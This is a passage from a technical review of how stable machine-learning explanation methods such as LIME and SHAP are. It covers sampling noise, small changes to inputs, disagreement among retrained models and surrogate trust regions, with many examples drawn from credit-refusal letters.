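Nearly equal attributions can produce both results. Suppose one run gives income 0.031 and debts 0.029, and the next swaps the two numbers. The leading feature has changed, but the distance between the lists is only 0.003. Very little noise is needed for such swaps. If income's true lead is half the standard deviation of the noise in the gap, and that noise is normally distributed, debts will come first in 31% of runs. Two runs will then disagree about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Hwang and colleagues think that small gaps explain their results, but they looked at average attributions and did not measure the gaps for individual applicants.

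The thresholds also matter. Hwang and colleagues took them from random reference models, which indicate how much two explanations would differ if chance partly determined them. For the distance measure, the reference model splits a fixed total T at random among d features, with an expected share ρ going to the r most important. The expected squared distance between two such splits is

2T²/(κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r))

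where a larger κ makes the splits more alike. They set T to 0.4 and tried a range of values for ρ and κ. For ten features, the lowest threshold this gives is about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, a typical run with randomly drawn rows was only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the answer based on the full training data. Two runs would have to differ by more than ten times that amount to count as a problem.

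For rankings, the reference model shuffles a shared order, multiplying a ranking's probability by q for each pair of features it orders differently from the shared order. With q between 0.3 and 0.5, the threshold for the top three is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. This makes the top-three measure strict, while the distance measure is lenient, which explains some of the contrast between them. The 42.9% figure does not depend on a threshold.

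Whether a swap matters depends on its cause. If income and debts are nearly tied, the bank can avoid misleading the applicant by saying they mattered about equally. That would not help Alice, because the attribution for her existing credit lines changed by a factor of about twenty.

### More samples, prior knowledge and better sampling

A bank can make SHAP repeatable by fixing the seed, but every rerun then uses the same arbitrary draw. Using more background rows reduces the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows cut that share to about zero. On German Credit, the share was 9–13% for the neural networks even with all 790 rows, because SHAP still sampled subsets of features.

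The computing time seems manageable for a single letter. With 100 rows, explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per borrower.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy for LIME, which they call S-LIME, decides during the run how many copies to draw. Before adding a feature, it tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up is larger than chance would explain. If not, it increases the number of copies from n to

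n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the score needed to pass the test, and Z_p is the score the lead achieved. If passing takes 1.64 and a run with 1,000 copies achieves 0.67, the next run uses about 6,000. A lead half as large needs four times as many copies, and an exact tie would need infinitely many, so S-LIME has an upper limit.

With a limit of 10,000 copies, S-LIME gave the same first four features for the breast tumour in every run, but the fifth varied because two features had almost the same local effect. Zhou and colleagues also explained a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs covering 24 hours of hospital records. For two patients, LIME's lists had average Jaccard indices between 0.17 and 0.37. S-LIME, with up to 100,000 copies, raised them all to at least 0.78. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not describe such a network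 well. Extra copies cannot fix that or remove the errors that Garreau and von Luxburg traced to LIME's bins.

BayLIME, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, introduced, combines each new estimate with prior knowledge about the features. Their formula simplifies, for one feature, to a weighted average:

estimate = (λ × prior + m × new estimate) / (λ + m)

Here the prior has the weight of λ samples, and m is the effective number of new samples. If λ is 200 and m is 100, two-thirds of the answer comes from the prior. Since the prior is the same in every run, the random variation falls to a third. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

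The prior can come from another explanation method or from explanations of similar cases, and it can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They had better results with priors from a tool that looks for hidden triggers, which they used to explain traffic-sign networks trained to misread any image containing a small planted pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the area BayLIME highlighted overlapped the pattern by 0.41 in one network and 0.64 in another, compared with 0.39 and 0.60 for LIME. These small gains show that a prior can make explanations more accurate as well as more consistent.

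Tan and colleagues' GLIME-Binomial removes the tiny weights by drawing copies with few missing patches more often. With unlimited copies, it gives the same answer as LIME. They prove that it can guarantee a given accuracy with far fewer copies than LIME's guarantee requires, but LIME may not need that many. Their experiments are more direct evidence that LIME needs more copies. At the default width, GLIME-Binomial gave stable lists with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME's index was still about 0.4 with over 2,000.

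The result at that width calls for caution. By the paper's formula, each patch stays on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), so for an image with 40 patches, only about one copy in 220,000 would have anything missing. A few hundred copies would almost certainly all be identical to the original image. A line fitted to identical copies, with LIME's penalty, gives every patch the same coefficient, so the top 20 patches would repeat only because the software breaks ties in the same order. The results at larger widths are more convincing, and GLIME-Binomial needed fewer copies than LIME there too. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches. It is also stable, but its explanations describe the effect of small changes to the pixels, not of removing patches.

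LIME may select the same features on every run and still miss the ones that matter for the case being explained. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data in which a decision tree sorts cases into six groups, and three of eight features determine the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that sort cases into groups and missed the ones that mattered within the group. For one case, sampling from a region a tenth as wide recovered the features that mattered. Zhang and colleagues knew how the labels were generated but not exactly what the forest had learned, so the forest could account for some of the mismatch.

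They also trained a forest to imitate COMPAS and found that LIME consistently selected race and age among its top five features. They considered these explanations trustworthy, partly because the results were so repeatable, and thought COMPAS probably used demographic features. But repeating LIME only shows that its explanation of the imitation is stable. As Rudin argued, an imitation can use race even if the original does not.

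### A repeatable answer to a different question

Hwang and colleagues found that clustering the background data with k-means greatly reduced the variation between SHAP runs. This standard method groups the training rows into, say, 100 clusters, and the centre of each cluster serves as a background row. Hwang and colleagues then compared the results with a reference that used all the training rows.

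For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with clustered data and 6% with 100 randomly drawn rows. Explanations from the clustered data were nearly the same every time despite this mismatch, while those from the random rows varied more but stayed close to the reference. The comparison is less controlled for neural networks, because some models gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs.

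For example, suppose a bank's model adds 10 points of risk for savings under 1,000 and 8 points for heavy debts. In the background data, half the people have no savings, half have 4,000, and nobody has heavy debts. An applicant has no savings and heavy debts. Half the people she is compared with also have the 10 extra points for low savings, so SHAP gives savings 5 points and debts 8. If clustering replaces the background data with one average person, that person has savings of 2,000 and no extra points. Savings then get 10 points and debts still get 8, so every rerun wrongly ranks savings above debts.

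Calling the second set of attributions wrong assumes that the bank wanted to compare her with its actual applicants. They are exactly right for a comparison with the average person. Hwang and colleagues make this point, and describe the gap as a divergence from a chosen reference, not as an error in every sense. The distinction is fair, but a cluster centre may not match any real person, so it is hard to see why an applicant would want to be compared with a hundred cluster centres. The difference is an error if the bank chose clustering only to save time and still describes the result as a comparison with its applicants.

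The same issue arises when each run draws new random rows. Each run is correct for its own 100 rows, so two conflicting runs can both be exact answers about different groups of people. Their disagreement is sampling error only if the question was about everyone in the training data. In that case, the target is the answer from the full training data, and the variation between runs shows how far a single run is likely to be from it.

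### Slightly changing the input

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola searched near each input for a point whose explanation was very different relative to its distance from the input. LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring points on a linear classifier, but very different explanations for some neighbouring points on a small neural network. They also made a barely visible change to a photograph that an image classifier had identified as a bull mastiff. The probability of that label went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different.

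They found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based methods. This is hard to interpret, because LIME and SHAP also vary when the input stays the same. Suppose two runs on the same applicant typically differ by 0.02. This noise alone produces a ratio of 0.2 when the researcher compares her with someone 0.1 away, and a ratio of 20 when the distance is 0.001. A search for the largest ratio will tend to find pairs that are very close together or runs that were unusually noisy.

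Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, avoided this problem by testing methods that give the same answer on every run: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image back through the network. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 in 512 images that a network had classified correctly. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps did not change much, however, so a person would have noticed less change than this figure suggests.

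Deliberate changes of the same size had larger effects. In one case, the network still recognised a truck, but the area marked as most important moved to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain why images are vulnerable with a model made of a single unit, g(w·x), where w holds the weights and g is a curve. The gradient for feature i is wᵢg′(w·x). A small change δ to the input alters it by a proportion of about

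(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, that sum is 100. Many changes that are too small to see can therefore add up to a large one. In a single unit, all the features' importance scores change by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. In a full network, the ranking can change because the same small input change affects each unit differently.

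More recent work first measures how much explanations vary when the method is rerun on the same input. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on text by replacing a few words with close substitutes, while keeping the predicted label and the most important words unchanged. In one example, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh place in the explanation of a diagnosis.

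For film reviews and the language model BERT, rerunning LIME on unchanged text kept 83% of the top five words, while running it after the substitutions kept 72%. Without the rerun, the whole loss of 28 percentage points would have been attributed to the new wording, although 17 of them occurred with no change in wording. Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using only 500 altered copies per explanation, which they say made LIME look far less stable than it is. They used 4,500 for the film reviews.

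### Whether the model or the explainer changed

A rerun baseline removes the effect of random sampling, but the model itself may still treat two similar inputs differently. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that, in their own results, the saliency map is correct both before and after the input is changed, and that the two maps differ because the network is fragile.

This is a good defence of the gradient's faithfulness, but it also limits what people can learn from the gradient. A doctor who looks at a saliency map usually wants to know which part of the scan mattered, and an answer that holds only for these exact pixel values is little help. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on the purpose. An explanation for debugging the model should include whatever influenced the output, even background noise, while one for understanding both the model and the thing it predicts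 should concentrate on features that the model uses consistently for similar inputs.

Researchers can separate the model's contribution to a difference between explanations from the explainer's by taking two further measurements for each pair of inputs. They rerun the explainer several times on both inputs to see how much its explanations vary by chance. They also test the model directly by making the same small changes to each feature of both inputs and recording the outputs.

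| Variation between reruns | Direct tests of the model | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the change in the explanation | Little difference between the inputs | Random sampling |
| Much smaller | Features' effects changed in the same way as the explanation | The model |
| Much smaller | Little difference between the inputs | The explainer's own settings |

LIME's bins can produce the last result. Suppose a model is linear, so the effect of income is the same for everyone, and incomes are normally distributed. With a very wide neighbourhood, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a coefficient of about −1.69 times the model's slope for someone in the lowest quarter of incomes, and about −0.43 times the slope for someone just over the boundary in the next quarter. An extra pound of income can therefore shrink the coefficient by about three-quarters even though the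 model's slope is the same, and rerunning LIME on the same input would not reveal this.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* offers a partial version of such a test by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal state. An explanation is then no longer penalised for changing when the output or internal state changes too. But the measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so an explanation could change by the right amount and still move importance to the wrong feature.

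Explanations can be checked more directly on models whose workings are known, and in such tests a less stable method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explanation methods using logistic regression and another simple classifier. LIME was the least stable of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

Mathematical results also connect the two sources. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove that if a model is likely to be smooth near an input, SHAP and some other methods have a guaranteed minimum level of stability there. The converse is not guaranteed, so an unstable explanation does not prove that the model is rough. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that SmoothGrad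 and C-LIME explanations change by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the size of the noise added to the input. Doubling the noise halves this limit, but it also averages the model's behaviour over a wider area, which can hide a real difference between two nearby applicants.

Another option is to change the model. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) treats the classifier and the explanation method as a pair, and smooths the classifier so that hiding or revealing a few features cannot change its output much. Smoothing makes it possible to guarantee that the prediction stays the same after small changes to the set of features an explanation selects. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes such guarantees as too conservative and instead estimates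 how often the prediction stays the same, which does not require smoothing. A bank that smoothed its model would have to use the smoothed version to make its decisions, because the guarantee would not cover the original.

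## Experiments that retrain the model and compare the explanations

The experiments in the previous section explain one model repeatedly. Other experiments test how much an explanation depends on which accurate model a bank happens to have. Researchers train many models on the same data, discard those whose accuracy is well below the best, and explain each remaining model's outputs for the same inputs. Many studies compare explanations only where two models give the same output. Explanations should differ when one network approves an applicant and another refuses her, but different explanations for the same refusal show the Rashomon effect directly. However, this restriction leaves out the applicants whose outcome depends on the choice of model.

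A pool of retrained models contains only the part of the Rashomon set that a particular training procedure reaches. In an extreme example, Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, and 50 different seeds all produced the same ranking of features. When they trained it on 50 random selections of 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features had an unstable order. Agreement within a pool therefore does not prove that all good models agree. A bank that always trains its models in the same way may still care more about the pool than about the whole Rashomon set, since the same procedure will produce its next model.

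### Measuring disagreement between predictions

Accurate models can also disagree about the output itself. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, use the term multiplicity for arbitrariness across models good enough that someone would be likely to deploy them. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of it for predictions, which *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) also uses. Both start from the most accurate model and all the others within a chosen distance of its accuracy:

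- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one of these models gives a different output from the best model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single one of them differs from the best model.

Suppose a bank has ten alternatives to its best model, and each reverses the decision for a different 2% of applicants. The discrepancy is 2%, because switching from the best model to any one alternative would change 2% of decisions. The ambiguity is 20%, because the choice of model affects the decision for a fifth of applicants. If all ten reversed the same decisions, both measures would be 2%.

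Accuracy limits discrepancy, since two models can disagree only on cases that at least one of them gets wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree on at most 20% of cases. Ambiguity can be much higher, and adding a model to the set never reduces it. For linear classifiers, Marx and his co-authors computed both measures exactly over the whole set. For neural networks, researchers must rely on a pool, which can miss ambiguous cases.

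Many lenders use a risk score rather than a yes-or-no prediction. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to scores and adds the range of risks that competing models assign to one person. In tasks from medicine, lending and criminal justice, competing models could give the same person substantially different risks. The amount of disagreement also depended on whether "equally good" meant having nearly the lowest loss or being nearly the best at ranking people by risk.

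### Starting weights, data order and dropout

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested three sources of randomness in neural network training: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which temporarily switches off random units during training, here with a probability of one half. For each source, they trained a pool of 100 networks that differed in nothing else, and they trained a fourth pool in which all three varied. They repeated this with four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes between weight updates) on five datasets, training 8,000 networks in total.

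Three of the datasets are tabular: spoken letters described by 617 numbers, handwritten digits described by 64, and waveforms described by 21. The other two contain small images, of clothes in Fashion-MNIST and of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. A network belonged to the Rashomon set if its test accuracy was within a chosen margin, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best in its pool.

On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually caused the most disagreement, in both predictions and explanations. Changing all three sources at once gave similar results to changing the weights alone. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout were more consistent. But those networks all used the same seed for their starting weights, so the experiment does not show whether they would have been as consistent with a different seed.

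The number of good networks did not predict how much they disagreed. Varying the starting weights spread the networks' accuracy more widely than dropout did. With batches of 32 spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points for starting weights and 0.9 for dropout. Fewer networks therefore came close to the best, yet these smaller sets often had higher ambiguity, even though larger sets have more chances to contain a disagreement.

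On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, so for up to half of the test images, at least two networks in the same set gave different labels. A typical pair could disagree on at most 28% of the images, because each network was wrong on about 14%. On Fashion-MNIST, where networks were wrong about 7% of the time, ambiguity was typically below 20%.

Apicella and colleagues then compared explanations for pairs of networks that gave an input the same label. They measured how many features the two explanations shared among their top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%. They used the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, and the overlap barely changed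 as the tolerance grew.

They suggest that the difference arises partly because two explanations of an image are more likely to overlap by chance, since the top tenth of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of a tenth of the features share about a tenth of their members on average, however many features there are. They also used a different kind of network for images, and acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the data.

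### Contradictory reasons for the same applicant

Two models can give an applicant different reasons without contradicting each other, but it is worse for her if one counts her existing credit lines against her and the other counts them in her favour. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often such contradictions occur on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset.

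Brunet and colleagues built two sets of models for each dataset. One contained 100 models that differed only in their random seeds. The other contained the best 36 of 1,224 models from a search over logistic regressions and two types of neural network. The models in this mixed set differed in type, settings and training rows. The researchers then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models in each set. The table gives average results for the three largest Shapley values, with 100 people as background data.

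| Dataset | Top three differ, seeds only | Top three differ, mixed set | Sign reversed, seeds only | Sign reversed, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Two lists count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has the opposite sign, but the order of the features doesn't matter. The lists often differed even when only the seed changed, but contradictions were rare. The mixed sets had far more contradictions, so a bank that switches to a new type of model because it scores slightly better risks contradicting its earlier explanations.

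Brunet and colleagues' comparisons included cases where the two models made different decisions. However, with a threshold that accepts half of applicants, two models disagreed on at most 12.7% of decisions in any experiment. So even in the most consistent row of the table, the models must have made the same decision for different reasons in at least roughly 23% of comparisons.

A linear model shows how contradictions can arise. Suppose every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the bank compares the applicant with the average person. The Shapley value of a feature is then its weight multiplied by its value, so it changes sign whenever the weight does. If the features are independent, a model whose squared error is within ε of the lowest can differ from the best model's weight by at most √ε. If the feature has a correlation of ρ with one other feature, the limit becomes

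√( ε / (1 − ρ²) )

With ε = 0.01, the weight can move by 0.1 if the features are independent and by 0.32 if ρ is 0.95. A weight of 0.2 in the best model is therefore positive in every good model in the first case, but can be negative in some good models in the second. Brunet and colleagues prove the general version of this result for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

A bank cannot reliably identify unstable explanations by looking for applicants whose predictions vary between models. On the UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver data, the correlation between prediction uncertainty and agreement between explanations was between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so uncertain predictions did tend to have less consistent explanations. The models can agree closely about an applicant's risk while responding differently to changes in her feature values,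 and Shapley values depend on those differences.

Caraker and colleagues simulated the effect on refusal letters. They created 10,000 loan applications with eight features, five of which were correlated measures of income such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. The most common change was between salary and bonus, a difference that might not matter much to an applicant. Because the simulation has so many overlapping features, the figure is not an estimate for real lenders.

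### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but that figure depends on how they defined "unstable". For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values on a fixed set of rows. They then compared the rankings of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a pair unstable if the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models, or at least three of the 20. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one unstable pair.

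By this definition, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). This is the share of datasets, not the share of rankings that are wrong or of people who would get a different explanation. A dataset with a hundred features counts as unstable even if only the features ranked 60th and 61st swap places. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that might change order, and 93% of those with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

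Twenty models are too few to measure a pair's instability precisely. If the less common order has a true probability of 10%, it will appear in three or more of 20 models only 32% of the time. The chance of detecting it rises to 79% if the true probability is 20%, and to almost 100% if both orders are equally likely. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75–85%.

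This conclusion does not account for false alarms, which could have made the survey overestimate the number of unstable datasets instead of underestimating it. A pair whose less common order has a true probability of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, it would have a 79% chance of containing at least one false alarm. Real pairs are not independent, so the exact figure would differ.

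The broad finding held under other settings. Caraker and colleagues repeated the test on eight datasets with deeper trees and with shallower, faster-learning ones, and the explanations were unstable on four to six of the eight. They caution that benchmark datasets may not be typical, because organisations sometimes remove overlapping features before training.

### When retrained models agree

Correlated features can still have stable rankings. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in data on 32,581 loans from the US lender Lending Club. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the models' outputs, so retraining never reversed their order. In breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance changed order only 2% of the time.

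More training data can also make explanations more consistent. Poiret and colleagues took the three best-performing types of model for each of five datasets and trained them on samples that doubled in size from 16 rows. They compared each model's SHAP values with a consensus, the average over all three models at the largest sample size. Agreement with the consensus rose with sample size on three of the datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes and reoffending. Below 128 rows, the explanations varied a lot. Part of the rise in agreement comes from the method, because the consensus includes the explanations from the largest samples.

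The other two datasets show that agreement alone is a poor sign of quality. On the easy Student dataset, the models predicted well and agreed even with small samples. On German Credit, none of the models predicted well, yet agreement was high with very few rows, fell as the sample grew, and then rose again. A bank that checked only whether its models agreed could therefore have trusted explanations of models that barely worked. Poiret and colleagues did not test neural networks.

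More data can make trained models more alike without shrinking the Rashomon set. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, the models "x₁" and "x₂" each have an error only 0.025 above the best, however many rows the bank collects. But with more rows, a training procedure that minimises the error more reliably lands near the best model, which uses both features equally.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) compared two types of model on 2,131 driving scenes. The task was to identify which object, such as a pedestrian or another car, had caused the driver's action. All 100 gradient-boosted tree models were within 5% of the best, as were 32 of 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. The researchers then used SHAP to rank more than 40 features describing the distance, position and movement of the relevant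 object.

Spieker and colleagues measured agreement on the full ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models give the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. For 32 networks, a W of 0.07 means the average correlation between two networks' rankings was about 0.04. When they included only models that had identified the right object, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks.

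Agreement about the most important features looked much better. Spieker and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale, Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is supposed to represent chance and 1 perfect agreement. But the version they describe assumes that two models classifying a feature as important or unimportant would agree half the time by chance. When only a few features can be important, models agree far more often than that, because most features are unimportant to both. If each model picked k of d features at random, kappa would be

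(1 − 2k/d)²

With 42 features, random choices would score 0.91 for the top feature, 0.58 for the top five and almost 0 for the top 20. The graph networks' score also fell as the list grew longer, so much of their agreement may be due to chance. The trees' score was steadier, which random choices would not produce, so their agreement is more likely to be real.

### Separating the models from the explainer

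Explanation methods that use random samples will give different explanations even for identical models. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues therefore measured this variation before comparing models. They trained 20 networks to classify news articles and 100 on each of three tabular datasets, about beans, breast tumours and radar signals. The networks for each dataset differed only in their starting weights, and the researchers kept only those within 5% of the best accuracy.

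They explained each input ten times with every method that involves sampling. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, KernelSHAP explanations of the same breast tumour differed by tens of thousands on average, compared with 0.45 with 50 samples. The large difference is probably because 25 samples are too few to determine attributions for 30 features. The number of samples needed for stable explanations also varied by a factor of up to twelve between networks trained in almost the same way, so a number that works for one model may be too low for another.

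Müller and colleagues then used 300 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP and compared networks on inputs that the networks labeled the same way. The networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, but their lists of top features differed widely in almost every case. Gradient-based explanations were still close together by Euclidean distance on the simpler tabular datasets. Small changes in the numbers can reorder a list, as in the SHAP reruns by Hwang and colleagues. Some noise also remained even with 300 samples. For KernelSHAP on news articles, the difference between reruns was still falling, from 1.71 with 150 samples to 0.95 with 300, so some of the difference between networks on those articles may come from the explainer.

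Caraker and colleagues compared the two sources of instability on the breast cancer data. When they explained 20 neural networks, 87% of pairs of features had an unstable order. When they explained one network 20 times with different background rows, the figure was 11%, and it fell to 4% with 200 rows instead of 50. Most of the instability therefore came from the models. The comparison would have been stronger if they had rerun the explanations for several networks, given how much networks varied in Müller and colleagues' experiment.

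Brunet and colleagues removed the explainer's random variation by using the same samples for every model, so identical models would always get identical explanations. This matters on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where Hwang and colleagues often got different top three features when they reran the explainer with only the background rows changed. If Brunet and colleagues had drawn new rows for each model, they could have mistaken much of that variation for disagreement between models.

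| Study | What differed between the models | How the study handled random variation in the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Apicella and colleagues | Starting weights, data order, dropout or all three | Used methods without random sampling |
| Caraker and colleagues, survey | Seed | Used SHAP for trees, which needs no sampling |
| Brunet and colleagues | Seed, or also model type, settings and training rows | Reused the same samples |
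| Müller and colleagues | Starting weights | Measured it and used more samples |
| Poiret and colleagues | Model type and training rows | Did not measure it |
| Spieker and colleagues | Seed | Did not measure it |

Changes in the data can also confuse the comparison. In another breast cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues, each of 50 XGBoost models had its own split into training and test rows, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. When all 50 used the same split, the number fell to 102. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test rows, but the training rows had changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

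Caraker and colleagues also compared SHAP with permutation importance, which scrambles feature values as Fisher and colleagues' reliance measure does. SHAP gave an unstable order for 180 pairs of features and permutation importance for 396. Both methods were unstable for 175 of SHAP's 180 pairs, which Caraker and colleagues take as evidence that the instability comes from correlation between features and not from the explanation method. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because permutation importance was unstable for 91% of all pairs, so about 164 of the 180 would have overlapped by chance.

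Even a deterministic explanation method can exaggerate the difference between two models, because a gradient may reflect only a tiny fluctuation in a model's output around the applicant's exact data. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap between explanations does not prove that two networks work differently. To check whether the models treat a particular applicant's income differently, the bank can make the same realistic change to it in both models and compare the outputs.

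## Experiments on whether local explanations hold for other cases and the whole model

People seldom apply a local explanation only to the input it was made for. An applicant who receives a letter saying she was refused a loan because of her debts will assume that the reason would still hold if she owed slightly less. A loan officer may expect the bank to refuse the next person with similar debts, and an auditor may read five hundred such letters to learn how the model works in general. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence. Extending an explanation to nearby inputs requires testing it throughout a stated region. Extending it to everyone who shares the stated reason requires checking what the model does with all of them, including those who differ from the applicant in every other way. Conclusions about the whole model require a collection of explanations, a rule for deciding which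 one applies to a new person, and a test on people whose cases did not contribute to the collection.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, want every explanation method to come with a document that states, among other things, whether its explanations apply to a single prediction, a subgroup or the whole model.

### The trade-off between fidelity, coverage and simplicity

A surrogate of a complex model can usually gain fidelity only by becoming more complicated or by covering fewer inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, illustrate this with a neural network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points. They drew a circle around one input, sampled 2,000 points inside it, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. As they shrank the circle, the regression matched the network more often, until further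 shrinking made little difference. The coefficient of the first feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones.

A model with one feature shows how the sign can change. The model x³ − x has a slope of −1 at 0. If inputs are spread evenly from −r to r, the best-fitting line has a slope of

0.6r² − 1

This is negative for small r and positive once r exceeds about 1.3. Each sign is correct in its range, so a reader who does not know r can learn little from the sign.

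Poyiadzi and colleagues also used decision trees as surrogates. When the trees could grow freely, they agreed well with the network at every radius, and smaller circles needed simpler trees. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend comparing surrogates at many radii instead of trusting one. That suits an engineer exploring a model, but a refusal letter can give only one explanation, so the bank would have to choose a radius and state it. Most of these experiments used artificial data with two features, so they don't show how steep the trade-off is for a real credit model.

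### Why a perfect fit at one input gives no radius

A surrogate can match the model exactly at one input and be wrong at inputs close to it. Suppose the model adds up d features, and the surrogate gives each a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. Both output 0 when every feature is 0. If every feature rises by w, the surrogate's output is too low by 0.25dw. This error reaches 0.25 at w = 1 with one feature, but at w = 0.001 with 1,000 features.

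Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use this example to test a search for the largest cube around an input in which an explanation's error stays within a chosen limit. The search runs the model at many points, and with too few it can overestimate the cube's size. With ten features, the correct half-width is 0.1. One version of the search returned 0.142 when limited to ten points per region and 0.1 when allowed 10,000.

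On real images and tables, the cubes were usually much larger for LIME than for SHAP. This comparison probably favours LIME, because SHAP divides one output among the features and is not designed to predict other outputs. On FICO credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused each LIME explanation for everyone inside its cube, which required roughly a tenth as many explanations and less than a fifth as many model runs. But this reduction depends on a loose tolerance. They allowed errors of up to 0.25, so a surrogate's risk estimate could be 45% when the model's was 20% or 70%.

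Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, use boxes whose sides can differ in length. A box can be long along features for which the surrogate stays accurate and narrow along the others, whereas a ball can extend only as far as the nearest failure in any direction. In an experiment with linear surrogates on artificial clusters of points with ten features, a ball around an input contained on average 0.5% of that input's own cluster, and a box contained 53%.

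Before accepting a box, the method draws random points inside it and rejects the box if the surrogate fails at even one. If the surrogate were accurate in less than 99% of the box, the chance that 459 random points would all pass is less than 1%, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The method tests many boxes, so it needs more points than this for each. In the boxes that passed, the surrogate was typically accurate in about 99.99% of the volume. But the guarantee covers a share of the box's volume rather than a share of real applicants, who may be concentrated in a small part of it.

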